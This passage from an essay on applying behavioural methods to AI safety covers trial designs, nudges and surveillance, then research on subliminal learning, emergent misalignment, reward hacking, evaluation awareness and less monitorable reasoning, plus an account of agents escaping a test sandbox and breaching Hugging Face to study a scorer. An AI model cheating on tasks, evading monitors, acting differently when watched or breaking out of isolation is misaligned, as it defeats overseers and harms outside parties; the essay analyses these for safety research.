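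|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Week 5 | 48% | 79% | 81% | 80% | 82% |
| B | Week 9 | 55% | 53% | 77% | 80% | 79% |
| C | Week 13 | 44% | 47% | 46% | 75% | 78% |
| D | Week 17 | 51% | 50% | 54% | 52% | 76% |

Each team improves only after it starts the change. If news of an accident at another company had caused the improvement, all four teams would probably have improved at about the same time. The analyst can strengthen the test by drawing lots to decide which team starts when. Four teams can start in 24 orders, so if the change had no effect, the chance of drawing the one order that matches the improvements would be about 4%. With three teams it would be 17%, which is too high to rule out luck.

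The design has weaknesses. Team D may hear about the change from Team A and start logging more faults early, which would make the pattern harder to see. Results from four teams at one company are also weak evidence about other companies, so other developers would need to repeat the test.

### A trial among 60 hospitals

Deployers far outnumber developers, so a conventional trial among deployers is possible. Suppose 60 hospital groups use an AI system to draft replies to patients. Researchers randomly select 30 of the groups, and nurses there start noting what a reply must contain before they open the draft. The other 30 groups carry on as usual. After a month of practice, an outside team adds 50 drafts with known errors to each group's queue over three months, and software prevents these drafts from reaching patients.

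The main outcome would be the share of planted errors that nurses stop. The researchers would also record how many sound drafts the nurses reject and how long they spend on each message, since a method that doubled the workload would not last. Some planted errors should be of a kind nurses have not been warned about, to show whether the method improves checking in general.

Nurses at one hospital group share training and habits, so 50 errors at one group provide less information than 50 errors spread over 50 groups. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of observations by

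1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of observations at each group and ρ is the proportion of the variation that comes from differences between groups. If ρ is 0.05, the divisor is 3.45, and the 1,500 planted errors on each side of the trial count as only about 435. If nurses normally catch half of the errors, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of about ten percentage points. Planting ten times as many errors would lower that to about eight points, whereas recruiting twice as many groups would lower it to less than seven.

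A good result would support using the method wherever people check routine drafts, but a developer would learn little from it about how its executives decide whether to launch a model.

### Could small measures displace large ones?

Chater and Loewenstein, who spent much of their careers on behavioural methods, object to the fourth premise. In *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2023), they distinguish policies that help individuals do better within existing rules (the i-frame) from policies that change the rules (the s-frame). They argue that behavioural scientists have concentrated on individuals, with modest results, and have drawn attention and support away from taxes and regulation.

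They also argue that this suits companies that oppose regulation. Fossil-fuel companies promoted the idea of a personal carbon footprint, and makers of plastic waste sponsored campaigns against littering. An AI company could likewise cite a staff training programme as evidence that it needs no outside inspection.

Experiments provide some support for the fear. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein asked people in 2019 whether they would introduce a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Support for the tax was 70% when it was the only policy on offer, but 55% when participants could also choose a nudge that automatically enrolled households in a green energy plan. In a later study, a green energy nudge reduced support for the tax from 45% to 26%, but a nudge about pensions had no such effect, so people were not just avoiding a second policy. Graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom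 had held a job in which they influenced policy, were also less likely to support the tax if they considered the green energy nudge first.

The effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the nudge would achieve. Support for the tax was 60% among people who considered the nudge first and 72% among those who were also told this, while support for the nudge hardly changed. People apparently saw the nudge as a painless substitute for the tax until they learned how little it would do. The three researchers recall in *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, an essay about these studies, that they ran them after Richard Thaler pointed out that nobody had shown such an effect.

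These were hypothetical choices, and later results conflict with them. Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, showed people in Iran and Australia different mixtures of individual and government measures. In their second experiment, with about 625 Australians, seeing only individual measures did not reduce support for government action. Participants rated lists of measures rather than choosing between a tax and a nudge, which may partly explain the different result.

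Several behavioural scientists replied to Chater and Loewenstein in the same journal. Cass Sunstein, who had worked on more than 2,000 regulations in the US government, knew of no case in which a measure aimed at individuals had stopped a larger reform. Chater and Loewenstein answered that other senior officials had told them of such cases, but neither side's recollections show how often this happens.

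Jiaying Zhao and Frances Chen argued in another reply that the two kinds of policy need each other. Vancouver banned food waste from ordinary rubbish in 2015, but years later residents were still putting a lot of it there. Moving compost bins closer to people's doors can raise composting substantially. A law that requires AI companies to keep test records could fail similarly if the logging software is slow. Chater and Loewenstein agree that the two can complement each other. They mainly fear that governments will use the easy measure instead of the hard one.

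In his reply, Thaler describes a "permission bias", meaning that researchers can test only what somebody in authority lets them test. An AI developer might welcome a trial of reminder emails but refuse one that lets testers delay a launch, so the published evidence would mostly concern weak measures. Company funding could have a similar effect. *The Influence of Private Interests on Research in Behavioural Public Policy*, by Bright, Parry and Thoma, treats that influence as a system-level problem in itself. For AI, one remedy would be a public fund that pays for trials and chooses what they test.

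Displacement is mainly a concern when the smaller measure is weak, especially if a company exaggerates its effect. Suppose a law would reduce serious AI incidents by 60% and has an even chance of passing. A behavioural programme that reduced incidents by 10% would be worth having unless it lowered the law's chance of passing by more than about 13 percentage points. If the programme reduced incidents by only 2%, a drop of between two and three points would cancel the benefit.

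Whether a measure acts on individuals or on the system also depends on whose choices are in question. Chater and Loewenstein note that a ban on displaying cigarettes is a nudge for smokers but a binding rule for shops. A developer that stops paying evaluators a launch bonus has likewise changed the rules for its engineers, but to a regulator it is still one company acting voluntarily. Chater and Loewenstein's criticism applies most strongly to training, reminders and awareness campaigns, which leave everyone's incentives unchanged, and much less to random assignment of auditors, which changes the system. A company or regulator that adopts a small measure can limit the danger by also publishing its measured effect.

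### Manipulation, surveillance and consent

A default can influence an engineer without her noticing, which some critics regard as manipulation. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein proposed that a government should not use any method it would be unwilling to defend in public. Telling people about a default may not weaken its effect much. Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) told people filling in a hypothetical end-of-life care form that its preset answers might influence them, and the preset answers still did. A company can therefore tell staff that the release form starts at "hold", and why. It cannot tell reviewers which errors it has planted without spoiling the test, but it can warn them that some are there.

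Surveillance is a more serious problem, because many of the methods need data on what individuals do. Daniel Ravid and colleagues (2022) combined 94 samples and found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved workers' performance, but some evidence that it increased their stress. Workers had better attitudes when the monitoring was less invasive and the employer was open about it. The studies covered monitoring in general, and few examined anything like a programme that gives people helpful feedback on one safety practice.

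At an AI company, monitoring could also make people less willing to speak up. Records of which transcripts an engineer opened could help her improve, but a manager could search the same records for a reason to dismiss her after she objected to a launch. Showing individual records only to the person they describe would reduce this risk, provided that an independent reviewer had to approve any other use. Reviewers of high-risk actions are an exception, because someone else has to know if one of them misses most of the errors planted to test them.

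Employees' consent to monitoring offers them limited protection. European data protection authorities advised in 2017 that employees can seldom consent freely, because they depend on the employer. A company would do better to negotiate the monitoring programme with staff representatives beforehand, including what it will measure and when it will delete the data.

Applied behaviour analysis has a troubled history. In an influential 1987 study, Ivar Lovaas reported that nine of 19 young autistic children reached normal intellectual and educational functioning after about 40 hours of treatment a week. Therapists used rewards, but also a loud "no" and sometimes a slap on the thigh. A school in Massachusetts was still giving some residents electric shocks in the 2020s, a practice the field's main international association formally opposed in 2022.

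Many autistic adults object to the treatment's goals as well as its punishments. They say therapists trained them to comply, suppress harmless movements and hide distress so that they would look less autistic. Henny Kupferstein (2018) surveyed 460 autistic adults and caregivers and found more symptoms of post-traumatic stress among those who had received the treatment. She recruited participants online, and behaviour analysts have criticised her sampling and questions, so the survey cannot show that the treatment caused the symptoms. But the survey's weaknesses do not justify dismissing the many first-hand accounts.

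Unlike a four-year-old child, an evaluation engineer took on her role voluntarily and can leave it, and recording test results is part of her job rather than her identity. The criticism of punishment therefore has little bearing on a programme that uses feedback and praise. The criticism of compliance is more relevant, because AI oversight needs people who will disagree with a manager, and a programme that rewarded a "positive attitude" could teach them to hide their doubts.

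The concept of social validity covers part of this problem. In 1978 Montrose Wolf urged his fellow behaviour analysts to assess it by asking the people affected whether they find the goals, methods and results acceptable. An AI company could ask its engineers these questions anonymously before and after a trial. It should restrict the programme to specific actions, excluding manner and opinions, and include at least one action that managers may find unwelcome, such as filing an objection.

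### When competition is the cause

A release manager may skip a test because she gives too much weight to immediate benefits, or because a rival will launch first if she waits. A checklist or a better understanding of her biases will not remove the competitive pressure.

In New York State, private garages carry out vehicle emissions tests, and drivers choose the garage. Victor Bennett and colleagues (2013) studied about 28 million of these tests and found that garages with more competitors nearby were more lenient. But competition does not always reduce safety. American airlines began competing much more freely after 1978, and accident rates continued to fall. The airlines were still under strict safety regulation, and passengers were likely to avoid an airline that had crashes.

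Competition also cannot explain every failure at an AI company. Anthropic gained no advantage over its rivals from the open connection in its tests, and a check would have taken a few minutes at most. OpenAI's launch of the sycophantic GPT-4o update is harder to classify, because a delay would have had some commercial cost. An analyst could distinguish the causes by comparing how often engineers skip quick and slow checks in the weeks before a launch and at other times. If they skip quick checks just as often when no launch is near, habit or poor design is a better explanation than competition.

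The table sorts methods by what they cost a company whose rivals don't use them. The last column is a judgement, not a finding.

| Method | Cost to a company that acts alone | Does it survive the objection? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic connection tests and default logging | Almost nothing | Yes |
| Feedback and thanks for reporting faults | Some staff time | Yes, unless the reports start to delay launches |
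| Planted errors for a deployer's reviewers | Reviewers' time | Yes, where the deployer pays for its own mistakes |
| Premortems and training about bias | A few hours | They may continue but will rarely stop a profitable launch |
| Letting testers delay a launch | Days or weeks | Only for short delays |
| A promise to pause, whatever rivals do | Possibly the company's position in the market | No |
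| Randomly assigned auditors and equal penalties for all | No disadvantage against rivals | Yes, if a government or the whole industry imposes them |

The objection is therefore strongest for the decision to launch, where a mistake could do the most harm. Even a rule that binds every company may not remove the pressure to launch early. Every garage in the New York study had to follow the same emissions law, but some still passed cars that should have failed.

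## Technical risks that good conduct does not remove

A developer with none of the human problems described so far could still release a dangerous model, because its engineers might have no test for the danger, or a test that the model passes for the wrong reason. This could happen even if researchers logged every anomaly the same day, engineers ran every required test, the release manager felt no pressure from rivals, and auditors whom the company did not choose repeated a fifth of the tests.

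A failure of knowledge occurs when nobody could have foreseen the harm with the methods available at the time. In a failure of conduct, somebody had the necessary information, or could have got it with an ordinary check, and did not act on it. The open connection in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests was a failure of conduct in this sense, even though everyone involved acted in good faith.

The boundary moves as researchers learn more. Once someone has published a description of a danger and a way to test for it, a company that skips the test can no longer claim ignorance. Researchers have documented four problems since 2025 that show where the boundary now lies. Unlike most of the evidence on behavioural methods, these findings come from AI systems themselves, though mainly from laboratory experiments.

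### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Developers often train one model on text written by another. In July 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed that a model trained this way can pick up traits that the text never mentions. They told a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out everything except plain numbers and trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the lists. When they asked this copy for its favourite animal, it chose the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the training.

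The researchers called this subliminal learning. It also transmitted misalignment, meaning aims or tendencies that an AI system's developers did not intend. An engineer who read every line of a misaligned teacher's filtered output would have found nothing wrong with it, but students trained on that output gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

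A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a student model with weights w answers an input x with w · x, and its teacher has weights w + d, where d is the change that made the teacher love owls. When the student takes one small training step of size α towards the teacher's answer, its weights change by α(d · x)x. The part of that change in the direction of d is proportional to α(d · x)², which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher therefore moves the student towards loving owls or leaves it where it was, whatever the input is about.

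Cloud and colleagues proved a similar result for neural networks that start from the same weights. In their experiments, the effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. In a follow-up later that year, Simon Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect was fragile and that rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. Both findings suggest simple precautions, such as recording which model wrote each dataset and avoiding teachers built on the student's base model. However, a developer may not know which trait to look for, as the experimenters did.

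### Broad misalignment from narrow training

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a different surprising effect, called emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

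For comparison, other copies of GPT-4o learned from the same flawed code, but in their training examples the user had requested such code to teach a computer security class. These copies did not become broadly misaligned, so the code alone can't explain the misalignment. The model seems to have generalised from what the code implied about the assistant who wrote it.

Later in 2025, a team at OpenAI found patterns inside such models associated with morally dubious characters, and largely restored good behaviour by retraining the models on a few hundred harmless examples. So a developer that knows about the problem may be able to detect and repair some cases.

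In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that the problem can also arise from a more ordinary fault, training tasks that allow cheating. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks that had this fault. The model learned reward hacking, or earning a reward without doing the task as intended. It also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, and tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials.

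When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated almost every time, but its wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. A conscientious engineer who had not seen this result would probably have told the model not to cheat.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change how it acts. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) measured it with 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling them apart, which means it would rate a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

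A model that can recognise a test does not necessarily behave differently in one. In September 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that they had trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding relevant information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it was probably being tested. When the researchers altered that reasoning, they found that the model took covert actions less often if it believed it was being tested and more often if it believed it was not. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

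Developers have not solved this. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes an open statement by the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where they believe nobody is watching. A revision of 9 September to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes a model that only reasons about how testers will grade it from one that acts on this reasoning and so undermines the result. According to the revision, OpenAI counts only awareness that the model puts in writing, so its figures would miss any unwritten awareness.

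### Reasoning that reveals less

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that many models write before they answer. A human or an automatic monitor can read it for signs of misbehaviour, but it may leave out what determined the answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

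OpenAI reported a further decline when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra can control its reasoning trace better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Forkast reports that the score for this control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%.

*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card's description of two kinds of tests that OpenAI ran on Astra. In standard tests, nobody interfered with the signals that the model gave to monitors, while in adversarial tests the researchers gave it a reason to evade the monitors. Astra could sometimes avoid detection in the adversarial tests, but its traces were also less revealing in the standard tests. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that monitorability was "significantly lower" than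 Sol's for most lengths of output.

Other results were better. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and in its alignment tests Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

The last figure is harder to interpret if monitoring has become less reliable. Suppose monitors catch 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's. If both models misbehave 100 times, Sol gets 80 flags and Astra gets 40, so Astra appears to misbehave half as often. OpenAI monitors actions as well as reasoning, so the real loss of detection may be much smaller. A company could estimate this loss by inserting examples of known misbehaviour, as a deployer plants errors for its reviewers, but only for kinds of misbehaviour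 it already recognises.

### What 300 clean runs can show

All four problems make a clean test record less reassuring, but even without them, such a record is weaker evidence than it seems. If a model fails each run independently with probability p, its chance of getting through 300 runs without a failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% for p = 1%. So 300 clean runs show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%.

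The 1% failure rate is an upper limit, and the true rate could be zero. But at 1%, a product that handles ten million conversations a day would fail 100,000 times a day. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the engineer would need about 30,000 runs without a failure, and the product could still fail 1,000 times a day.

The table shows how quickly the limit rises as the runs become less informative. The second row covers the case where a model always behaves well when it recognises a test.

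| What the 300 clean runs were like | Runs that count | Highest failure rate consistent with them, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, and similar to real use | 300 | 1% |
| The model recognised 80% of them as tests | 60 | 5% |
| Ten situations, each repeated 30 times with the same result | 10 | 26% |
| The model recognised all of them as tests | 0 | No limit |

A model may behave differently in a different setting even if it recognises none of the tests. In preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure outside its task could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of a released product. Suppose such a model fails in 5% of runs in a research environment and 0.05% of runs in the product. It would have an 86% chance of completing 300 runs in the product without a failure,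 and those runs would provide almost no evidence about its failure rate in the research environment.

OpenAI's September revision to the system card makes the same general point that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. BP's falling injury rate at Texas City was similarly misleading because it measured a different risk from the one that killed 15 people.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

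Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. It ran the models as separate agents in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from each other and from the internet.

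The agents used a shared store of software packages to leave each other messages, and they found a flaw in it that let them reach the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes that model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered the other agents in the attack.

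Most of the agents on the message board seem to have started looking for ways to cheat because they could not do their tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to attack in the intended way.

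OpenAI says the agents were searching Hugging Face for solutions to their tasks, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many were already sure that their task had no legitimate solution, and they expected the scorer to check for cheating, although OpenAI had not built such a check. The difference matters for prevention because, if METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the agents' reason for studying the scorer.

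The table sorts the main contributing factors. The facts come from the accounts by OpenAI and METR, but the classification is a judgement.

| Contributing factor | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet around 26 May, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not see its significance in early July | Conduct | The company had the information, but it did not reach the right people |
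| On 27 June responders traced an alert to the test, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop | Conduct | They could have paused it while they investigated |
| Many workloads used the same login for the package store | Engineering | Separate logins are an established precaution |
| OpenAI monitored reasoning traces mainly in its staff's coding work and much less in research runs | Engineering, after a choice about priorities | The method existed and could have covered more |
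| The package store had flaws that its maker did not know about | Engineering | Nobody could repair them in advance, but extra barriers could have limited the damage |
| Training had sometimes rewarded cheating and searching outside the task | Engineering and model behaviour | Faulty tasks gave the reward, but their effect on later behaviour was hard to predict |
| Agents with separate tasks organised themselves and took risks for one another | Unknown model behaviour | OpenAI knew of no earlier attack of this kind |

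Better conduct might not have been enough to prevent the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises failures of conduct, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. After an outage on 4 July, however, responders took the package store offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the flaws they had found. Testing resumed on 7 July. Within a day agents had reached the internet again, and they later used a separate flaw that nobody had known about.

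The responders were repairing software, and would probably have acted differently if they had understood that the agents were cooperating. Someone who knew about the message board could have told them. Even then, nobody had enough experience with such groups of agents to predict that hundreds would join an attack on another company. The incident therefore does not belong entirely to either category, and removing one cause would have left the others.

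OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the judgement after it knew what to look for. OpenAI now also expects responders to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. That rule would have made pausing the test the default on 27 June, when staff apparently needed a reason to stop it.

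METR's account also has limits. Two of its employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, and the agents made errors that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the evidence on that question comes from OpenAI itself.

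### Is reward hacking unintended reinforcement?

Some behaviour analysts see reward hacking as unintended reinforcement. A developer who rewards a model for a result it got by cheating may make the cheating more frequent, just as a teacher who gives a disruptive pupil attention may make the disruption more frequent. On this view, methods for finding and changing reinforcement should work on models too.

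The comparison fits reinforcement learning well, a common form of training in which software adjusts a model's weights so that actions followed by a reward become more likely. OpenAI describes an agent that had to set the time on a social media post but had no control for doing so. The agent searched its surroundings, found a way around its restrictions, changed the time and received a reward. The missing control was the antecedent, the search was the behaviour and the reward was the consequence. OpenAI found that such searching became more frequent during one of the training runs that produced the model behind most of the attack.

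Training can quickly make rare cheating common. Suppose a model cheats on 1% of its attempts at an impossible task and receives no reward for failing honestly. If each round of training doubles the odds of cheating, the model will cheat on about 56% of attempts after seven rounds. A behaviour analyst would reward a better alternative, in this case an accurate report that the task can't be done. If that report earned as much reward as cheating, training would no longer favour cheating over reporting, and if it earned more, cheating should decline. Developers could reinforce such reports by including in training some tasks they know are impossible.

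A 2025 post on the blog of ABAI, the Association for Behavior Analysis International, argues for studying AI systems with the kind of basic experiments that researchers once ran on animals. It suggests first testing whether AI systems react as animals do to simple rules for when a response earns a reward. Such experiments would be quick, and a researcher can restore a model to exactly the same state before each trial, which is impossible with a person. But the post warns that AI behaviour may not closely parallel human behaviour.

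The analogy is less reliable when the same behaviour can have different causes inside a model. Suppose three models each complete 300 test runs without cheating. One has learned not to cheat, another cheats only when it detects no monitoring, and the third would cheat but has not found a way. Their records are identical, but they could behave very differently after release.

People's behaviour can have hidden causes, and functional assessment deals with this by varying the conditions. The same approach would help with AI models. Giving a model an easy way to cheat should expose one that had behaved well only because it hadn't found out how to cheat. But exposing a model that cheats only when it detects no sign of being observed requires a situation that it can't recognise as a test, and researchers are finding such situations harder to create. They may also be unable to recreate the conditions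 that matter most, such as access to a real bank's systems, without causing the harm they want to prevent.

In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments, models cheated almost every time, whether or not the instructions called cheating acceptable, but the instructions changed how badly the models behaved elsewhere. A behaviour analyst could describe the instruction as an antecedent, but that description would not have predicted this effect. Subliminal learning is harder still to explain as reinforcement, because the student model only imitates lists of numbers, yet it acquires a preference for owls that nobody rewarded.

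Some of the Hugging Face agents also risked failing their own tasks in experiments that could help only other agents, which a simple account of reward would not predict. OpenAI thinks their cooperation came from training in which agents earned rewards for working together. The agents may also have treated messages from other agents as instructions. These explanations call for different remedies, such as changing how developers reward teamwork or teaching agents to distrust messages from unapproved sources.

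The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and, for the most serious ones, investigate what "motives" lay behind them and how training produced those motives. To do this, researchers will need to examine models' internal workings as well as their behaviour. Behavioural evidence can still rule out some explanations. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to serve any very long-term goal.

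### Who looks for the problems

People still decide whether to look for technical problems. OpenAI discovered how much cheating had increased during training by reviewing millions of past runs after the incident. The records already existed, so an earlier review might have found the trend before July. A reviewer could not have predicted where the trend would lead using existing methods, but a rising rate of cheating is worth reporting anyway.

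Disclosure is also a matter of conduct. OpenAI published Astra's loss of monitorability on launch day, when it could have mentioned only the better results. Outsiders would have struggled to discover the loss in the time they usually get. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, had agreed on five working days with Astra before its release and received four. Under the testing standard SecureBio follows, at least 20 are often necessary.

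Acting on a disclosure is harder, partly because other companies' decisions matter too. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' concern about Astra's design, which passes information repeatedly through the same parts of the model. Several worried less about Astra itself than about other developers copying the design and extending it until nobody could read their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Although engineers can measure how readable a model's reasoning is, executives decide how much readability to give up for better performance.

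None of this provides the missing science that David Robinson called for when he resigned from OpenAI. A careful company will still meet questions that no test can answer, such as whether a model that passed every test recognised them all as tests. But it can decide in advance how to treat an unanswered question. If a safety framework requires evidence that a model will not attack other companies' systems, and the engineers report that they can't tell, the release manager could treat that report as a failed test. The model would then stay in a restricted environment until somebody finds a better test, which may take much longer than any launch schedule allows.
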